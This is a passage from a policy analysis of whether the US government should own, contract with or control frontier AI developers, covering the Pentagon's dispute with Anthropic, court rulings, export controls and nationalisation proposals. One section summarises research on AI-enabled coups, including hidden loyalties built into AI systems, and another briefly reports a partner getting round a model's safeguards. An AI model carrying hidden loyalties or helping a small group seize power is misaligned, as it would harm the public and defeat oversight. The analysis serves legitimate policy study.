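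Some of this is speculative, but Washington is already trying to influence what models output. Draft legislation from Senator Marsha Blackburn would, according to her office, write into law President Trump's order that agencies buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Such a rule applies to the government's own purchases, and the First Amendment restricts what officials can make a private company say to everyone else. If the government owned the model, it would be much freer to control its output.

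Adam Thierer argues more broadly in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that state ownership would endanger speech and replace competition with politics, because officials would decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He rejects minority stakes and profit-sharing for the same reason, calling them "soft" nationalisation. But the argument about competition applies much better to a merger of all the developers than to a passive stake in each, which would leave them competing.

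People with very different politics also distrust the state. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a column extracted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), thinks the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that this can happen to the United States. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) supports public ownership but warns that elites could keep control of AI under it.

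Supporters of ownership can answer that the state will get powerful AI anyway. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos in June 2026. But a private developer can refuse some government requests. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At a state-owned developer, only the staff could refuse, and they might lose their jobs for it.

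### One project or several?

The danger of concentrated power is greatest if the government merges the developers into a single national project. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A leader no longer needs their consent if AI systems can do their work.

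The three researchers describe several routes to a takeover. A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then use. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan and carry out the takeover. Company executives, as well as heads of state, could attempt any of these. A merger would make the last route easier, because no rival would have comparable models with which to uncover or resist the plot.

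In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson expected a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but were unsure how it would affect the race with China or security against theft. They tentatively opposed it, mainly because it would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner took the other side, arguing that a constitution, courts and elections constrain the government, while nothing comparable constrains a chief executive. This is a good argument against letting one company dominate, but it is less convincing if several companies remain and the government can regulate them all.

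The main argument against having several developers is that they may race each other and neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, caution slows a team down, and the winner's caution determines the risk of disaster. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

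In a made-up example of the problem, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize, and a hasty winner has a 10% chance. If both take the same approach, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, it finishes first 80% of the time. The table gives the average return to one company.

| This company | If the other is careful | If the other hurries |
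|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 49 | 20 |
| Hurries | 72 | 45 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. Each then expects 45, compared with 49 if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is 10% instead of 2%. A merged project with no rivals would be careful, because it would expect 98 from caution and 90 from haste.

But if the second competitor is Chinese, the numbers in the table stay the same. Merging the American companies removes the pressure to hurry only if Chinese developers are too far behind to matter or agree to be careful too. Within the United States, an enforced licensing rule that required the same precautions of both companies could have a similar effect.

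### Slowing development down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, but it could not make OpenAI do the same. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law. So an industry-wide slowdown probably needs the government.

National security does not require the government to own frontier AI. The Progressive calls for a moratorium on new facilities and computing capacity for training the largest models until enforceable standards are in place. This is feasible because training on that scale needs specialised chips, land, permits and grid connections, all of which officials can withhold. However, developers could still train better models on the chips they already have, so a moratorium would slow them less than its supporters might hope.

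Ownership also would not make the government willing to slow down. In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order asking developers to submit their models for review 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks called to argue that the delay would hold American developers back against China (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The order he signed in June asked for up to 30 days. A president who gives way over a review period might not pause a project his own government was running to beat China. A state project could even speed up development, since the federal government can spend far more than any company.

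State ownership could be more useful after an international agreement. Treaties bind states, and a government that ran the only American project could order it to stop and admit foreign inspectors without having to compel several companies. But Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI.

### Racing China

Aschenbrenner thought that competition with China would force the government to take charge. Cowen argues that nationalisation would hand the lead to competitors, according to the summary of his column in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). He accepts that top-down control worked for the Manhattan Project, but argues that the private sector built the strongest AI models, even in China. He adds that governments have a poor record with advanced software and that the best researchers earn tens of millions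 of dollars.

This argument is strongest against an agency staffed by civil servants. At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the scientists work for the contractor, which can pay them more. But federal rules cap how much of any one contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, at well under $1 million a year. Unless Congress changed those rules, the contractor would have to find scientists who would accept much less than Meta offers.

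Pay is only part of the problem, because when staff leave, much of a developer's knowledge goes with them. jhallard imagines a dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. Staff comply but work more slowly, and a few important researchers resign. Investors become alarmed, so the government has to guarantee the company's computing bills and takes board seats in return. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The scenario assumes that almost everything goes wrong, but it shows why seizing today's best model might gain the government little, since a rival could overtake that model within a few months.

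A government takeover would be easier if AI did more of the research. jhallard suggests that a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may collapse under pressure, while one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. The government might therefore do best to wait. But automation would also make a takeover more dangerous, because fewer people could refuse to help with abuses.

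Some critics doubt that nations are racing. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that the real contest is between American and Chinese companies fighting for market share, and that people mistake it for a contest between countries. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the story of a race helps American companies by bringing them government support and making regulation look like a threat to national interests. These are good reasons to distrust executives who invoke China, but they do not show that the rivalry is imaginary. The use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks suggests that part of it is real.

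### How China steers its developers

China has left its leading developers largely in private hands and directs them through what The Cairo Review calls "state steering". Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. State-owned companies, urged on by their supervising commission, are building computing capacity that private developers can rent. The current five-year plan also covers official evaluation of models and national monitoring of computing power. A 2025 law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy.

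The state sometimes takes a small stake. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is now a major AI developer. The stake gave the investor the right to appoint a director and works much like a golden share.

State steering also has drawbacks, since a developer that answers mainly to officials may lose its best engineers and experiment less. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese developers have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, though a senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese armed forces. The United States also could not simply copy China's approach. Beijing can rely on informal guidance because Chinese companies have little power to refuse, whereas American companies can go to court.

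### How Beijing might read an American takeover

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might consider harder measures in response to a serious AI accident, a war over Taiwan, loss of control over computing power, or a developer that became indispensable while resisting official guidance. It might also do so if evidence showed that American developers had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with different interests. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with stricter licensing and direct instructions.

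Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic's engineers inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let private values get in the way of its security interests. If the US government then took over the frontier AI developers, Beijing might conclude that a secret military programme was near success and respond with one of its own. But if Chinese officials already assume that the developers work for the American state, they might learn little from a formal change of ownership. They would probably pay more attention to whether the models were moved into classified facilities.

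State ownership might also deter customers in other countries. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicts that nobody abroad will trust a company partly owned by the US government, and compares this with American distrust of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Huawei is formally owned by its employees, but Americans distrust it because they suspect that the Chinese state can influence it. Foreign customers could suspect the same of privately owned American developers. The US government has already shown, by restricting Fable 5, that it can interrupt their access to a private company's model.

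### Which claims support ownership

The danger of theft is a reason for security rules and for government help in meeting them. Military need is a reason to guarantee the government access, which a contract can do if both sides agree in advance which uses the company may refuse. The risk of accidents and the pressure to race are reasons for licensing rules that cover every developer. The government would need new powers for much of this, but it would not need to own shares in the companies. Competition with China counts against a takeover, at least while the work depends on researchers who can leave.

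The objection that private individuals should not control such a technology at all supports state ownership more directly, because regulation limits what the owners can do but still leaves them with the profits and the initiative. But public ownership would meet this objection only if it came with strong limits on the officials in charge, because otherwise they would take over the power that the executives had held.

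The government would also have a practical reason to own a model that was too dangerous to sell to anyone. Investors pay for training because they expect customers to buy the result. If the government banned all sales but still wanted the model for defence, it would have to pay for the training itself, and it could reasonably insist on owning the weights and the building that housed them. This would justify a state-owned site for a few models without requiring the government to take over the rest of OpenAI's or Anthropic's business.

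## How does defence contracting work, and how much control does it give the state?

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used frontier models since 2024. In early 2026 its relationship with Anthropic broke down over who decides how the military may use a model. The dispute is the best available test of how much control a contract gives the state.

### How the Pentagon buys a model

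Officials first choose a type of agreement. Under ordinary procurement rules, an agency publishes its requirements, companies compete, and losing bidders can protest the award. If there is little competition, the seller usually has to certify its costs so officials can judge whether the price is fair.

The rules are looser for products that the seller also offers to the public. The seller of a commercial item does not have to certify its costs, on the theory that the market keeps the price reasonable. The agency also normally accepts the seller's standard licence if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. This works well for ordinary software such as word processors, but an AI developer's standard licence comes with a usage policy that prohibits certain uses. Arms makers do not attach similar restrictions to the missiles they sell.

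An **other transaction agreement** is exempt from most of the ordinary contracting rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for prototypes, partly to attract companies that don't usually do defence work. The two sides can negotiate almost everything, including intellectual property and terms of use. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can buy the finished product from the same company without another competition. That saves time but gives early suppliers a big advantage.

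Military users often get a model through another company. Palantir, for example, builds models into its software, and Amazon hosts them on its government cloud. Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov, its model for national security work, through such partners since March 2025. The partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California's August ruling in one of two lawsuits over the dispute. So the policy's restrictions reached the department through the partners' contracts.

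The government also has to approve the company and its systems. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance. The cloud provider and the department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. After that, the developer can see little of how the model is used. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered, so it has to supply a new model to change anything.

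Anthropic's policy for defence users was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, and it might never have known if the department had broken them.

### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made four large awards to frontier developers in the summer of 2025.

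| Developer | Date of award | Ceiling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | Supplies GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff, and Maven, Palantir's military software |
| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | $200 million over two years | Excluded from defence work |
| Google | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | Supplied the first model on GenAI.mil |
| xAI | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | Supplies GenAI.mil and Maven |

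A ceiling is the most the department may spend. The department committed just under $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement. A month after the July awards, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, so the developers presumably wanted a foothold in government more than the revenue.

### Two limits and a deadline

In autumn 2025, the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

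Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine it with other records to track millions of people. Autonomous weapons are not illegal either, and Pentagon policy allows them subject to senior review and rules on human judgement. The dispute was therefore mainly about uses that might be lawful but that Anthropic thought unsafe or wrong.

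On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, kept exchanging drafts in respectful emails, but the disagreement had reached the press.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, which seemed inconsistent with designating its maker a supply chain risk.

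Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He issued the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said he thought they were "very close here".

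The military could not stop using Claude immediately. The Pentagon was still using it in late March to support the bombing of Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
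|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
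| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic was not an adversary likely to sabotage anything. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to ban defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

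The Washington judges had already refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported in April that the decision kept Anthropic out of defence contracts but let it work with other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

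The main Washington ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but wrote that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent.

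Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If so, the refusals are rather weak evidence, because Lin's ruling records that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

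Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, so both rulings can stand. But Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the Washington majority attributed its action to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

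Under the Washington ruling, a defence secretary who found the risk serious enough might be able to exclude any major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic has argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 13 October, it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

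The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence.

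### Leaving one vendor for several

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The move took roughly seven months.

Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He also claimed that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But this official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where staff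 could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is little evidence of which model is better.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic may be incomplete. In November, Michael insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not using it for war or supply-chain activities or for anything Anthropic refused to support, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which leaves room for other uses. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in June.

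Anthropic has made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, available to American public bodies through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Cybersecurity teams must pass Anthropic's own verification programme to get access. The company therefore decides which parts of the government can use the model, even though another part treats the company as a security risk.

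### What other developers agreed to

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the protections in it were "safety theater". Yet OpenAI says its contracts contain limits very similar to Anthropic's. In July it said they bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

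These limits are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every contract. Perhaps the limits mostly restate what the law and Pentagon policy already forbid, or leave the department to decide what they mean and when they apply. In either case, OpenAI would have given up the final say that Anthropic wanted to keep.

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. The Pentagon used a government version of xAI's Grok inside Maven during the war with Iran, and its AI chief said the system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

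### What a contract gives the state

A defence contract gives the government secure access to a model. Officials can vet the supplier, test the model and run it inside a classified network where the developer cannot watch or interfere. They can negotiate for reserved computing capacity, and a priority rating under the Defense Production Act would put their order ahead of other customers'.

The money gives the government much less leverage. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $90 million a day, so the $200 million ceiling was worth a little over two days' revenue. The designation was a far bigger threat because it affected other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Much of this pressure came from Hegseth's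 ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which Lin found he had no power to impose. A developer that relied on defence work for most of its income would be easier to pressure.

An ordinary purchase also doesn't let the government decide how the developer trains its models. In the California case, the government admitted that it would have worried about Anthropic secretly changing a future model no matter what the contract allowed. A clause permitting all lawful uses lets the customer ask for any of them, but the model may still refuse. The department could pay for a model trained to its own specification and test it for unwanted refusals, but it would then have to cover more of the training cost.

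The government also gets no say over whom else the developer supplies. It restricted access to Fable 5 as a regulator, not as a customer. Nor can it count on a supplier that wants to leave. A delivered model would keep working if the licence allowed it, but the government would get no new versions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it has not yet had to deal with a developer that left without helping.

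### Veto or safeguard?

Supporters of the department think the dispute shows that a private company can hold a veto over military policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be very badly suited to air defence.

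Others see private ownership as a safeguard, because it lets a company refuse unlawful or unwise uses. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, had backed the company earlier in the case. Lin replied to the department in March that it "could just stop using Claude".

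The military replaced Claude within months, so Anthropic's refusal was not much of a veto. It was not much of a safeguard either, unless OpenAI's similar limits turn out to restrict what the military does. A single company's refusal mostly changes who supplies the government. It would change what the government can do only if no other developer could match the company's model, or if all the leading developers refused the same thing.

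The refusal did not stop the department, but it brought the question of military AI into public debate and before two courts. Those courts ruled on how the government had treated a supplier, not on whether the military should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could settle that question by law for every developer at once, including a state-owned one.

### A few developers and a few arms makers

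The Pentagon is used to depending on a few companies. It reported in 2022 that the number of large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. Only one American shipyard builds aircraft carriers. The Pentagon is much less dependent on AI developers in one respect, because replacing Claude took months and replacing that shipyard would take many years.

However, the shipyard is just as dependent on the Pentagon, because it has no other buyer for its aircraft carriers. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government. Arms makers also build to government specifications, often with government money, and need permission to sell abroad. A frontier developer depends less on the government than any large arms maker does, because it designs its models for millions of other customers and can afford to lose the Pentagon's business.

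The government can own a product and still depend on its supplier. The Pentagon owns its F-35 fighters, but it never obtained all the technical data needed to maintain them, so it relies on Lockheed and other contractors for much of the work. Similarly, the government can run a copy of a model on a classified server but needs the developer for the next model.

The department can protect itself by keeping several AI suppliers, and it now says it wants to. But it has to test and secure each model separately, and software built around one may not work well with another. Having several suppliers also offers little protection if they all object to the same use. In that case, the department could still run a freely available model on its own computers, a fallback it doesn't have for aircraft carriers, though the model would be some months behind the best.

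## Could the US government lawfully take over an AI developer, and what would it cost?

Congress could nationalise an AI developer by passing a law and paying the owners. The president almost certainly could not do it alone, although existing laws give him a good deal of control over what a developer sells and to whom.

### Seizure without Congress

The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, so President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no statute, but relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief and argued that the army could not do without steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress,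 and that neither provided it.

Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest against Congress's wishes. Truman's case was weak because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and decided against it. A president who seized OpenAI would have a similar problem. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gave presidents the power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

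The president also has a narrower power under the Selective Service Act of 1948. He can place a compulsory order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and if the company refuses to fill it, he can take possession of the plant and run it. But Congress wrote this power for factories and mines, and it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an article or material. The government would also have to pay fair compensation, and it would gain possession of a facility but no shares in the company.

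### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts normally set this at fair market value on the day of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, that trade secrets count as property. So the government would probably owe a developer compensation for taking its model weights, even if it left the rest of the company alone.

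A temporary takeover can also be expensive. The government seized a coal mine during the Second World War to end a strike, and the Supreme Court later made the government pay for a wage rise it had imposed on the owners. If the government took over a loss-making AI developer, taxpayers could have to cover some of the losses.

A failed developer would be much cheaper to take over than a healthy one. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand its stake in AIG in return for the 2008 loan. But he awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan their shares would have been worthless. An appeals court later threw out the ruling, holding that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. The judge's reasoning suggests that the owners of a bankrupt developer might get very little, while the owners of a healthy one could insist on its full value.

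### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, appears to still be in force. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the law on 2 September, and the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* confirms that the final version extended a neighbouring provision to 11 December. Unless Congress acts again, the president will lose most of his DPA powers within a week, as he did for several weeks in late 2025.

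Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. The government still pays for what it gets. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject such an order if it does not sell the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could therefore argue that it does not sell a model without its usual restrictions, though nobody has tested that argument in court.

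Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government offer loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In July 2025 the Pentagon used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) points out that the act does not explicitly authorise buying shares. MP Materials also agreed to the sale, so the deal sets no precedent for a forced purchase. DPA funding is also too small to buy a company like Anthropic. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all DPA work since the 2020 fiscal year, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's value.

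The government therefore could not use the DPA to carry out the uncompensated takeover that Spencer Ackerman wants. The requisition power no longer exists, and it required just compensation when it did. Congress could restore the power, but it could not remove the duty to pay through ordinary law, because that duty comes from the Constitution. At most, a president could use DPA orders to pressure a developer's owners into selling. If the government claimed so much of the developer's capacity that its other customers left, the owners might agree to a low price. A court might well decide that this was in effect a taking.

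Congress seems more inclined to narrow the act. A bill to renew it until 2031 would limit Title I to declared emergencies and bar share purchases that brought the government's holding in a company to 15% or more. Officials would have to sell any shares they bought as soon as commercially feasible. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no version of its own by August.

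### Control through export rules

The government used export law to restrict Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

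The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a working cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes verbal evidence of a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

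On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards.

The legal basis was new and shaky in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never applied that rule to every foreigner worldwide.

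The department had also never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Three times between 2009 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members did not think the law already covered it.

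In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the government had a plausible case. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. A control on the weights would be easier to defend, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers without reaching ordinary customers. An American customer with staff in Canada sued over the letter, but the government has since withdrawn it, so the courts may never settle the question.

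For 18 days, then, the government decided who could use two of the world's most capable models, and it did so without buying a share or paying compensation. Anthropic would probably have struggled to recover its lost sales, because courts seldom treat a temporary restriction on a product as a taking. The effect also spread to OpenAI, which did not have to be sent a letter before it delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 that month at the administration's request, as CTV News reported.

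This kind of control mostly lets officials stop things. The letter did not give them the weights, a share of the profits or a say in what Anthropic researched next, and it could not have made the company sell a model it wanted to withhold. The letter also affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

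Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging a model's risks and of remedies proportionate to those risks. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets fair and open procedures. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that only Congress can set up an independent body to test and license models.

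### Sanders's bill

The most detailed proposal for public ownership is Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The bill would therefore cover chipmakers such as Nvidia and many data centre owners as well as frontier developers.

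A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI work, which is very little time. Google, for example, would have to separate its models and AI data centres from its search engine, although both use the same technology.

Each company would then pay a tax in newly issued shares. The "50%" is measured after the new shares are issued, because the bill requires the Treasury to hold half of all outstanding shares after the tax. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 more to the Treasury. If it issued only 50, the state would hold 50 out of 150, or one third. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, the tax would double the number of shares. An investor who owned 10% of the company would be left with 5%, and the company would receive nothing in return.

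This tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. That would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and the Treasury owns half. The company sells $20 billion of shares to new investors and is now worth $220 billion. The Treasury must still own half, or $110 billion, and the new investors own $20 billion. That leaves the original private shareholders with $90 billion, down from $100 billion. They lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises, so they would probably prefer it to borrow, and more debt would make it more likely to fail.

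An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving office.

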